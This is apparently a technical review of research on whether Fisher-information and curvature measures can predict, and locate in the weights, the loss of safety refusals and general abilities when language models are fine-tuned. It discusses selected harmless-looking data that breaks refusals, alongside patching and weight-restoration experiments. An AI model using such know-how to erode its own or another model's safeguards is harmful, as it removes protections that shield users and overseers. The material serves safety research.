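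The formula has worked well for quantisation, a different kind of weight change that rounds weights to store them in fewer bits. Orr, Ribar and Luschi (2025), in *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation*, used it to predict the resulting harm. They kept only the average diagonal entry for each weight matrix and tested the predictions by adding random noise to the weights. The predictions were good enough to decide which matrices needed more bits, which saved up to 0.25 bits per weight in language models. However, random noise is an easy case because the errors in different weights are independent, so the interaction terms average to zero, leaving only the diagonal. Fine-tuning changes weights in a coordinated way, so its interaction terms may not cancel.

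Fine-tuning also often changes a model's predictions a lot. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 66 pairs of fine-tuned and base models and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte, or roughly 1.1 nats per token at about four bytes per token. In the tea-and-coffee model, the quadratic formula overestimates a shift of that size by about 40 per cent. The average can also combine tokens whose predictions barely changed with tokens whose predictions changed completely, and the formula would be accurate only for the first kind.

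### How training could turn towards safety

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals. It defines a skill, such as refusing dangerous requests, by a set of prompts with ideal answers. The model's utility for that skill is the average log-probability it gives to those answers. If the base model's answers match the ideal ones exactly, the utility lost in fine-tuning equals the KL divergence from the base model on the skill's prompts. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss is therefore ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix averaged over those prompts.

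Springer and colleagues call the directions with the largest eigenvalues of this Fisher matrix F the sensitive subspace. Suppose a model has 3 billion weights and its sensitive subspace has 1,000 directions. A weight change in a random direction would have, on average, only about one part in 3 million of its squared length inside the subspace. They prove that the expected harm from a random change of length η is about η²/2 times the average eigenvalue of F, so the harm is tiny if nearly all the eigenvalues are.

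Real fine-tuning does more damage than this. Springer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made a chat model comply with dangerous requests. One explanation is that fine-tuning gradients aren't random, and some tasks push the weights along sensitive directions from the first step. Springer and colleagues focus on a less obvious possibility, that the gradient starts out perpendicular to the sensitive subspace and turns towards it later.

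A model with two weights shows how. Weight a helps with the new task and has no effect on refusals, while refusals depend on weight s with Fisher information of 100. Let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −a − as.

At the starting point, a = s = 0, the gradient is −1 for a and 0 for s, so the first step changes only a. Once a has increased, raising s also lowers the loss, so training starts to increase s too. After a short training time t, a is about t and s is about t²/2. The harm to refusals is ½ × 100 × s², which grows 16-fold when the training time doubles, from 0.00125 nats at t = 0.1 to 0.02 nats at t = 0.2.

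A developer who checked only the first gradient would have found no risk. Springer and colleagues argue that this is why removing the sensitive part of a gradient isn't enough if the sensitive directions are computed only once, at the start.

### From the turn to a fourth power

Their theorem generalises this example. They assume that training follows the gradient continuously, so that dθ/dt = −g(θ), and that three conditions hold at the base model:

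- A few directions hold nearly all of the skill's Fisher information.
- The part of the gradient inside the sensitive subspace has a length of at most ε, a small number.
- The gradient turns towards the subspace at a rate of at least γ, measured as the length of F^½P(∇g)g. P keeps only the part inside the subspace, and F^½ gives more weight to more sensitive directions.

The first step finds how far training moves into the subspace. Differentiating dθ/dt = −g once more gives d²θ/dt² = (∇g)g, so

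θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + terms of order t³.

By the second condition, the part of −tg inside the subspace is small. Under the third, the next term is large enough to matter, so the sensitivity-weighted distance into the subspace is at least (γ/2)t², minus a small multiple of εt and terms of order t³.

The second step turns distance into harm. The lost utility is at least half the square of that distance, minus an error of order ‖Δθ‖³. Once the t² term outweighs the εt term, this gives

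½ × (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8.

In the example, γ is √100 × 1 = 10, so the formula gives 100t⁴/8, or 0.02 nats at t = 0.2, as before.

The second step has a gap. Most of the movement is along the harmless direction, so ‖Δθ‖ grows in proportion to t and the error can be of order t³. For short training times, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could cancel the whole bound. The paper's proof includes this t³ term at first, then drops it without explanation.

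The gap matters because a small change to the example makes the result fail. Suppose that refusals depend on s − a²/2 instead of on s alone. The Fisher matrix and the gradient at the starting point stay the same, so all three conditions still hold. But training raises s by almost exactly a²/2, so the two effects cancel, and the harm at t = 0.2 is about 0.000002 nats instead of 0.02. The three conditions therefore don't guarantee harm that grows with the fourth power of training time. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues add the condition that the sensitive subspace doesn't rotate too quickly compared with γ. My modified example would fail that condition, so a version of the bound may hold for models whose Fisher matrix changes slowly.

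Springer and colleagues' claim that the loss of alignment is "structurally inevitable" holds only under their conditions. The argument covers the early part of training, requires γ to be above zero, and treats training as a smooth path, whereas developers train in separate steps and usually use Adam. It also assumes that the base model is already optimal, so any change in its answers to the safety prompts counts as harm, even one that makes it more cautious. They show that a weaker assumption is enough, which is that the harm near the base model is at least as large as the quadratic formula predicts, apart from a cubic error. They didn't measure γ in a real model, because that takes too much computation, and they measured harmfulness only at the end of training, so their experiments don't test the turn or the fourth power.

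### Testing the Overlap Score

What the experiments do test is whether the base model's Fisher matrix can tell harmful fine-tuning from harmless. For each weight matrix, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. They compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection, which multiplies it by a matrix of random signs, and built a small Fisher matrix F from the results. They compressed the weight change in the same way, giving a vector v, and calculated

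Overlap Score = vᵀFv.

Apart from the missing factor of ½ and the compression, this is the quadratic formula applied to one weight matrix, including interactions between its weights. F is an empirical Fisher because it uses fixed answers.

The eigenvalues of F fell off sharply, which Springer and colleagues take as confirmation of their first condition. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, if each answer supplies one gradient, a matrix built from 100 answers can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096 for any model.

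They then fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. Six of these had 100 examples each. Another language model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful):

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
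| Random instructions (Alpaca) | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Selected instructions (Alpaca Top 100) | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the two sets of bad advice had Overlap Scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the first three datasets had much lower scores. The exception was Alpaca Top 100, a set of ordinary-looking instructions that earlier researchers selected for their ability to break a Llama model's safety training. It raised the Llama model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70, but its score didn't clearly stand out from those of the harmless datasets. An auditor would most need a warning in cases like this, where reading the data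 reveals nothing wrong.

The mathematics data also fit the theory poorly. They raised the Qwen model's harmfulness to 3.42, close to the 3.78 from risky financial advice, yet Springer and colleagues group them with the low-scoring datasets. The score may be more useful for identifying which datasets contain bad answers than for predicting how much harm they do.

Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that either LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which makes the original Fisher matrix less reliable, or the turning effect is stronger with LoRA. The quadratic formula depends only on the final weight change, not on how training produced it, so it should work equally well for LoRA if the change is small enough. The failure is more striking because harmfulness varied most in the Llama model trained with LoRA, from 1.10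 to 4.89, which should have made the datasets easy to tell apart. Two of those runs ended slightly below the base model's 1.11, which doesn't fit the claim that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness.

The scores were generally highest in the query and key matrices. Springer and colleagues suggest these matrices may matter more for alignment, but they didn't graft or revert them, so this is only a hypothesis about location.

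### Does the score measure more than size?

Doubling every weight change quadruples the Overlap Score, so a dataset could score high only because it moved the weights further. Springer and colleagues don't compare the score with the squared length of the weight change. Six of the datasets had the same number of examples, so their runs probably had similar numbers of steps, which limits differences in the size of the weight changes but doesn't rule them out.

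The random projection makes this comparison more important. Compressing two vectors to 4,096 numbers adds an error to their dot product of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, times the product of their lengths. The score squares these dot products, so the errors can't cancel, and on average they add an amount proportional to the squared length of the weight change. For a matrix with 4 million weights, two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0005, which is much smaller than this error. The score therefore mostly measures the size of the weight change unless the cosine similarity between the weight change and the safety gradients is well above 0.016. Repeating the calculation with random weight changes of the same length would show how much of the score comes from the projection error.

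It's also unclear how specific the sensitive subspace is to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the main directions in which alignment or safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the safer models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along those directions. The models trained on mathematics were better at it, and those trained on harmful answers were more harmful, than when random directions were kept instead. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, removing the same directions reduced mathematical ability faster than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones.

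Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions affect behaviour in general. They found them by singular value decomposition, not from a Fisher matrix, so the result doesn't directly contradict Springer and colleagues. But it suggests computing a second Fisher matrix on ordinary helpful answers as a control for the Overlap Score. If both matrices rank the datasets in the same order, the score isn't specific to safety.

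### Size, direction and forgetting

*MixSD* does compare Fisher scores with size, for general abilities instead of refusals. The Fisher-based ratio described earlier, which the paper calls the alignment ratio R, correlated with forgetting at 0.56 to 0.82 across about 40 checkpoints per model size. The paper doesn't give a correlation for the Fisher-weighted displacement Q, which is twice the total Fisher change score, although Q is what the quadratic formula uses to predict the shift in outputs. But it lists R and ‖Δθ‖² for 12 finished models of each size, and multiplying the two gives Q up to a constant. Across those 12 models, the correlations with lost accuracy are:

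| Base model | Squared size ‖Δθ‖² | Displacement Q | Alignment ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Q does only slightly better than size alone, which is consistent with the earlier example of a model that forgot less despite a higher total score.

The ratio R does much better in the two larger models, which supports the paper's claim that direction matters more than size. But with so few models, single runs have a large effect. In the 8-billion-weight model, leaving out the run with ordinary fine-tuning on trivia lowers R's correlation to about zero. R may also partly reflect the training method, because ordinary fine-tuning often had both the highest ratio and the greatest losses.

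The models' mistakes help explain why Q does badly. After ordinary fine-tuning on the larger set of invented facts, the smallest model got many MMLU questions wrong. In 50.7 per cent of these errors, it brought up invented names from the training data, and in another 48.0 per cent it gave a short stock answer without any reasoning. Only 0.4 per cent were genuine attempts that reached the wrong answer. The model was applying its new behaviour to unrelated prompts. Outputs this different from the base model's are well outside the range where a quadratic formula is reliable.

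Measuring the shift in outputs directly can predict forgetting much better. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so networks could solve the task perfectly with very different outputs. The researchers then checked how well various measurements accounted for the loss of accuracy on clothing:

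| Measurement | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model, on the new task | 96% |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 58% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 34% |

Weighting by Fisher information predicted forgetting no better than the largest singular value, which needs no gradients or data. This is a poor result for the Fisher matrix because Shenfeld and colleagues computed it on the old task, where the forgetting occurred, but measured the KL divergence only on the new task. They also trained a network on the labels that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence, and this network forgot less than any other. That experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the shift in outputs affects forgetting.

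The relationship is weaker in language models. KL divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to 27 per cent of the variation. However, it estimated each divergence from only 100 examples.

A measured divergence also has no breakdown by weight. To connect it to a location, an auditor would still need grafting or reverting tests.

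### When side effects can't be avoided

Springer and colleagues mainly study training that starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study the simpler case in which training overlaps with those directions from the start. They prove a lower bound on "spillover", their term for a change in the model's outputs on inputs outside the fine-tuning task.

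Their model outputs numbers and trains on squared error. Let J(x) be the gradient of the output for input x with respect to the weights. Each step of gradient descent is a combination of the gradients for the fine-tuning examples. If the weights move so little that these gradients hardly change, the whole weight change stays close to the space that they span, which is called the tangent space. The matrix

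K = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)],

averaged over other inputs, measures how sensitive the outputs are elsewhere. It equals the Fisher matrix of a model whose outputs have normally distributed errors with a variance of 1. The overlap γ² is the smallest value of vᵀKv for any direction v of length 1 in the tangent space.

The proof is short when the output is a linear function of the weights. Let r hold the changes that fine-tuning must make to the outputs on its own examples, and let σ be the largest factor by which those outputs can respond to a weight change. Fitting the examples then requires a weight change of length at least ‖r‖/σ. This change lies in the tangent space, so the average squared change in the other outputs is

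ΔθᵀKΔθ ≥ γ²‖Δθ‖² ≥ γ²‖r‖²/σ².

Awasthi and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear models, with different constants, as long as the weights stay close to their starting values.

Suppose a model has two weights and its output for the one fine-tuning example has gradient (3, 4). To raise this output by 1, gradient descent changes the weights by (0.12, 0.16). This also changes the output for an input with gradient (4, 3) by 0.96, almost as much as for the fine-tuning example, but doesn't change the output for an input with gradient (4, −3). The same small weight change produces both results, so its size doesn't predict the side effects.

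In this setting, the base model's Fisher matrix predicts what fine-tuning will change, but the conditions are restrictive. Language models train on token probabilities instead of squared error, and the bound gets weaker as the number of examples grows. Because γ² is the smallest sensitivity in the tangent space, a single flat direction is enough to bring the bound close to zero, and a larger dataset is more likely to contain one. The bound also covers any change, including improvements.

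Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on linear regression and small neural networks, including one with a single attention layer. They changed the labels of a few examples from one group of inputs and measured the effect on another group. This spillover grew as the two groups shared more directions. In a further test, they moved the second group further away by making its inputs larger, and spillover grew again. They take this as evidence that similarity between inputs can't explain spillover, but the test is weak evidence about similarity because, in a linear model, an input ten times as large produces a change ten times as large.

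They also added a penalty on the distance between the fine-tuned and original weights. In the attention network, this greatly reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large. This penalty applies equally in all directions, while EWC and the K-FAC penalty of Porrello and colleagues penalise movement more heavily in directions that matter to other tasks, which is closer to what the theorem suggests.

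## Did a change in Fisher curvature locate where refusal broke?

An auditor who has both the base and the fine-tuned model can compute a Fisher matrix for each and look for layers where the matrices differ. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* for chat models that had stopped refusing dangerous requests after harmless fine-tuning. They conclude that refusal broke in the feed-forward matrices of the last few layers.

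### A collapse after 25 updates

The study began with the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Guo and colleagues gave each model extra safety training on either 256 examples or about 10,000, pairing harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned every weight on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. With batches of 20 and five passes through the data, this took only 25 updates. Another language model judged the answers to HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests:

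| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original chat model | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen, original chat model | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% |

One existing explanation is that refusal breaks because of a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this on the Llama models by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least. The models still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests, so conflict can't be the whole explanation.

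Other abilities also suffered, though less than refusal did. In the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.1 to 47.2 per cent, a loss of about 40 per cent of its lead over random guessing.

### Measuring sharpness by layer and module

Guo and colleagues computed a separate Fisher matrix for each weight matrix b in each layer:

F_b = (1/N) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ,

where g_i is the gradient of log p_θ(y_i|x_i) with respect to the weights in b. They took the largest eigenvalue of F_b as the sharpness A_b, which measures curvature in the steepest direction. The curvature drift between two checkpoints is

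log₁₀ [A_b(after) / A_b(before)],

so a tenfold rise gives 1 and a tenfold fall gives −1.

The down-projection, the last matrix in a feed-forward layer, has 58.7 million weights in this Llama model, so its full Fisher matrix would be far too large to store. But with 100 texts, that matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a 100 × 100 table of dot products between the texts' gradients, divided by 100, and using the table takes much less computation.

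To measure curvature for safety, Guo and colleagues used 100 harmful prompts from the safety training set, with refusals as the fixed answers. For comparison, they trained a separate model on SciQ, a science quiz, and used 100 quiz questions with their correct answers. The curvature results appear to come from Llama alone, since they include layers up to number 31 and Qwen2.5 7B has only 28 layers.

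Safety training reduced sharpness on the harmful prompts about 100-fold in most layers. Alpaca training then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last few. In the final down-projection matrix, sharpness rose by a factor of 11.2 on the harmful prompts (a drift of 1.05), but only by a factor of 1.2 on the science quiz.

Guo and colleagues interpret this as a failure of "routing", in which the model still recognises a harmful request but its late layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. In their account, the increased sharpness marks where in the network the connection between recognition and refusal has become fragile.

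### Evidence from activations and recovery

They looked for the same pattern in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They used a logit lens, which applies the model's final read-out to this total after an earlier layer to show which tokens score highest at that point. At the first token of the answer, they measured the refusal margin, which is the highest logit among a set of refusal words minus the highest among a set of compliant words.

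In the safety-trained Llama model, the logits of refusal words overtook those of compliant words near the output. After Alpaca training, the refusal logits still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliant logits rose earlier and went higher. This suggests that fine-tuning left some of the refusal signal in place and that the models had begun to diverge before the last layer.

Activation patching provided a causal test. Guo and colleagues ran both models on the same prompt, copied the residual stream after one layer from one model into the other, and let the rest of the network finish. With m for the average refusal margin,

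effect = [m(patched) − m(recipient)] / [m(donor) − m(recipient)].

The effect grew with depth. Copying the safety-trained model's final-layer state into the Alpaca-trained model restored 96.9 per cent of the difference in margin, and copying in the opposite direction removed the preference for refusal.

Refusal was also easy to restore by training. After the 100-example fine-tune, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0 per cent. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the one with 256.

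*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that safety behaviour could be recovered in Qwen2.5 7B. After three restoration steps, the model's losses on harmful examples correlated at 0.996 with the original model's. Both results support the claim that fine-tuning did not erase what refusal depends on, but neither shows which weights fine-tuning changed. Guo and colleagues could strengthen the claim by giving the same ten examples to a model without safety training, to check that refusal isn't simply quick to learn.

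### Sharpness may follow the wording of the refusals

Much of the curvature evidence also fits another explanation, though this comes from analyzing the method and not from an experiment. The study used an empirical Fisher matrix, with written refusals as fixed labels. An empirical Fisher shrinks as a model learns its labels, as *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) also notes. The prompts came from the safety training set, so sharpness would probably have fallen during that training even if the model's outputs stayed just as sensitive to its parameters.

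Alpaca training would then have raised the empirical Fisher again by making the refusals less likely. A modest drop in their probability could explain the rise in the last layer. In the earlier two-answer example, a drop in probability from 0.97 to 0.90 raises the empirical Fisher 11-fold but the true Fisher only threefold.

The original chat model partly supports this reading. It was about 100 times sharper than the safety-trained model, although it gave unsafe answers to only 6.2 per cent of HEx-PHI requests. It may have refused in its own words while giving GPT-4o's wording a low probability. However, it resisted only 44.8 per cent of requests in another benchmark, StrongREJECT, so some of its sharpness could reflect weaker safety.

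The largest eigenvalue also depends on how similar the gradients are. For 100 gradients of length 1, it is 1 if they all point the same way and 0.01 if they are all perpendicular. Sharpness can therefore rise a hundredfold without any gradient getting longer. Refusals tend to resemble one another more than quiz answers do, which may be why the largest eigenvalue made up 49 per cent of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27 per cent for the quiz. A useful control would be to measure sharpness on many harmless prompts that all have the same stock sentence as their answer.

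Guo and colleagues' best reply is that a general loss of fit should increase sharpness throughout the network, whereas the middle layers became flatter. The quiz results also weaken the simplest version of the objection, because the share of wrong answers rose from 9.1 to 22.6 per cent while sharpness in the last layer barely changed. The late layers do seem to have changed in some way specific to the harmful prompts. Perhaps the gradients there became more alike because the model now made the same error on every prompt, favouring a compliant first word, but nobody has tested this.

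### Curvature can rise where no weight moved

Even with a perfectly estimated true Fisher matrix, curvature drift would not by itself show where refusal broke, because it does not include the weight change Δθ. A weight's gradient depends on the activation entering it and on how the rest of the network uses its output. Changes elsewhere in the network can alter both, so a weight's curvature can change even if fine-tuning left that weight unchanged.

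For example, suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the gap between the logits of two answers is z = w₁w₂. Fine-tuning raises w₁ from 0.1 to 0.3 and leaves w₂ at 1. If p is the probability of the first answer, the true Fisher information is p(1 − p)w₂² for w₁ and p(1 − p)w₁² for w₂.

| Weight | Change in fine-tuning | Fisher before | Fisher after |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | +0.2 | 0.249 | 0.244 |
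| w₂ | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0220 |

The Fisher information of w₁, the only weight that changed, falls slightly, while that of w₂ rises almost ninefold. The Fisher change score of w₂, by contrast, is zero. The final down-projection in Llama could likewise become sharper because earlier layers were sending it different activations.

Guo and colleagues measured the increase in sharpness after refusal had collapsed, so the increase may be a result of the collapse instead of its cause. Before Alpaca training, the safety-trained model was flat on these prompts. If its curvature was really 100 times lower than the original model's, a weight change of the same size along the sharpest direction should have shifted its outputs about 100 times less. Yet after the training it gave unsafe answers 59.6 per cent of the time, not far below the original model's 75.4 per cent.

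Springer and colleagues argue that the Fisher matrix changes during training, so the route to collapse might have become sharper along the way. Measuring sharpness and refusal after each of the 25 updates would show which changed first. Fisher-based methods can't simply assume that curvature is stable, though *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, for example, assumes that the overall size of the Fisher matrix stays roughly constant when a pretrained model is fine-tuned with a small learning rate.

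Measuring curvature in models trained with less damaging methods could provide a further test. After Alpaca training with LoRA, the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples gave unsafe answers to only 11.0 per cent of the requests. With ASAM, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss, it gave unsafe answers to 42.1 per cent. Guo and colleagues attribute this protection to lower sharpness near the output, but they report no curvature measurements for these models. If sharpness near the output didn't follow the same order as the rates of unsafe answers, their account would be much harder to defend.

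### What patching the final layer can show

The 96.9 per cent figure is weak evidence for the last layer, because almost any fine-tuned model would give a similar result. Only a normalisation step and the read-out matrix come between the final layer and the logits, so copying the final state transfers nearly everything that determines the next token. Even if fine-tuning had changed only the first layer, the patch would restore 100 per cent of the margin, because the donor's state already includes the effects of its unchanged first layer.

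Full fine-tuning can also change the final normalisation and the read-out matrix, but a patching result close to 100 per cent suggests that those changes mattered little. Patching one layer earlier is more useful for learning about the last layer's own weights, because the last layer still has to run. Guo and colleagues report that the effect became dominant only at the last layer, which gives their account some support.

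But they replaced the state at just one token position. Later layers could still attend to the unpatched states of the prompt, which makes early patches less effective. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, instead replaced the state at every position and every step of the answer. They judged the other patches against the last-layer patch, which they treated as the ceiling. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal began to return when they patched around layers 15 to 17 of 32, even though the altered later layers were still running. Their fine-tuning data were harmful, so harmless data might give a different result. Still, the contrast fits *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which found that the choice of metric and patching method can change which components look important.

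Patching the middle of the network doesn't establish where the change is either. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) note in *Representational Inertia* that if patching in an earlier checkpoint's state at some layer reverses a behaviour, either the change lies at or before that layer, or the later layers also changed but can't overcome the older state. Across 29 combinations of models and behaviours, they found no reliable relationship between the depth at which behaviours reversed and the depth at which the weights had changed.

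Other activation studies had mixed results. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) fine-tuned guard models, which screen requests for safety, on harmless Alpaca data. Their internal states drifted most in the last 35 per cent of the layers. This partly supports Guo and colleagues, but the drift covered many layers and could have started with small changes in earlier ones. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compared methods of repairing safety in Qwen2.5 7B. One method's effects appeared mainly at layers 22 to 27, while another brought the model's states on legal prompts close to a safe model's by layer 4.

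### Three tests that would separate the readings

| Test | If late weights broke refusal | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the true Fisher, using answers sampled from each model | Sharpness still rises mainly in the late layers | The rise shrinks or appears elsewhere |
| Use harmful prompts that were not in the safety training set | The pattern stays much the same | The pattern weakens or disappears |
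| Restore only the late down-projections to their values before Alpaca training | Refusal returns, and the control edits restore much less | Refusal stays broken, or the controls restore it equally well |

The first test is practical because, according to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, sampling works well for individual blocks of the true Fisher. The third test matters most because the first two only check whether the measured pattern is real, and the two-weight example shows that a real rise in curvature can appear in the wrong place.

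The restoration experiment needs a random-mask control, matched for how far the weights moved, and a second control that restores the down-projections in other layers. The final down-projection holds only about 0.7 per cent of the Llama model's weights, so if restoring it clearly beat both controls, that would be strong evidence that refusal broke there. But if changes in several layers were each enough to stop refusals, restoring one layer would not help. Grafting only the late changes onto the safety-trained model would show whether they are enough to break refusal.

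Guo and colleagues don't report this test, and no published version of it for harmless fine-tuning has been found. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) shows why the controls would matter. It shifted the refusal behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B and two other models, then restored the outputs of selected layers. Restoring feed-forward outputs undid more of the shift than restoring attention outputs at the same layers. Restoring randomly chosen feed-forward layers also undid part of it, though less than restoring the selected ones.

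The closest experiment on weights is by Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. They copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, and counted refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts. These are the results for their Llama 3.1 8B pair:

| Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward matrices | 21 | 4 | 17 |
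| All attention matrices | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First half of the layers | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed-forward matrices, layers 8–11 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Feed-forward matrices, layers 28–31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The late layers alone did not account for refusal. When Zong and colleagues added feed-forward blocks one at a time, choosing the most useful block each time, they picked layers 8 to 11 first in every case. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) used a learned mask to find the weight changes behind refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, and these were also unusually common in the second quarter of the layers. The location may differ in other models. In Zong and colleagues' Qwen-based pair, copying the second half of the layers produced 44 refusals on a larger set of 100 prompts, compared with 24 for the first half.

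These experiments test which weights install refusal, whereas Guo and colleagues ask which changes break it, and the answers can differ. Suppose refusal depends on the product of an early signal a and a late signal b, both 0 in an untrained model and 1 after safety training. Copying b alone into the untrained model doesn't produce refusal, because a is still 0. If harmless fine-tuning then sets b to 0 in the safety-trained model, refusal disappears, and restoring b brings it back. The late layers could therefore be where refusal broke even though they can't produce it alone. Restoring the late down-projections would test this directly.

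## How accurate is localisation when the true location is known?

Two methods can agree on a location and both be wrong. For example, a Fisher change score and a learned mask might both place a new behaviour in the last few layers because both favour layers with large gradients, whether or not those layers carry the behaviour. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out that grading one method against another's answer as if it were the truth is circular, because this measures only how far the two agree.

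Grafting and reverting avoid this problem by testing behaviour, but they can't rule out that other locations would pass the same test. Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to rank the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by how much restoring them to their values in the base model reduced refusals. Restoring 1 per cent of the weights removed refusals and kept the model's other abilities, but restoring a different 1 per cent might have worked just as well.

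To test a localisation method against a known location, a researcher can train new information into chosen weights only, then check whether the method finds those weights. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, did this with 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose a small random share of the weight vectors in the feed-forward layers and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then measured recall, the share of the trained vectors that each of five localisation methods found.

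In a second test, Chang and colleagues applied the same methods to passages that models had memorised in ordinary pretraining, and switched off the neurons that each method selected. The five methods ranked in the same order in both tests, with a learned mask first. This is some evidence that methods that accurately find planted locations also accurately find natural ones, although only five methods were compared. When the 0.5 per cent of neurons that the learned mask selected in Pythia-6.9B were switched off, the model could no longer reproduce 57.7 per cent of the memorised tokens on average. For all five methods, switching off the selected neurons also damaged the model's memory of other passages, so no method isolated the neurons for a single passage.

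The first of these tests is too easy for an auditor who has both versions of the model. Chang and colleagues froze all the weights except the planted ones, so subtracting one version from the other reveals the planted weights exactly. A useful test for model diffing must also change the other weights.

### Personal data in chosen weights

Boglioni and colleagues built a test with known locations by continuing the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text and 3.4 billion tokens about invented people. They divided 1,200 of these people into six groups and assigned each group a separate random 5 per cent of the weights. None of these weights were in the input embeddings, the normalisation layers or the last two transformer layers. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could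 change any weight.

The aim was to see whether unlearning methods, which try to remove particular information from a trained model, change the weights that hold it. Boglioni and colleagues asked each method to remove one kind of detail, such as email addresses, for people in three of the groups, and to keep another kind for people in the other three. They tested three methods:

- SimNPO trains the model to give the unwanted answers a lower probability, without first choosing a location.
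- AlphaEdit changes feed-forward output matrices in layers that earlier research linked to factual recall.
- MemFlex compares the gradients for the information to remove and the information to keep, and edits only the modules where they differ.

They also built an oracle, which received the true mask and trained only the weights inside it.

Boglioni and colleagues measured precision by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Each weight gets a score, such as how far unlearning moved it or how far it returned towards its value before the planting. The AUC is the probability that a random planted weight scores higher than a random other weight, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They tried several scores for each method and kept the highest AUC, which favours every method.

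These are the results for removing email addresses from the larger model:

| Method | Unwanted tokens still reproduced | Probability of the answers to keep | Change in MMLU score (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 1.5% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | 0.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | 100.0% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
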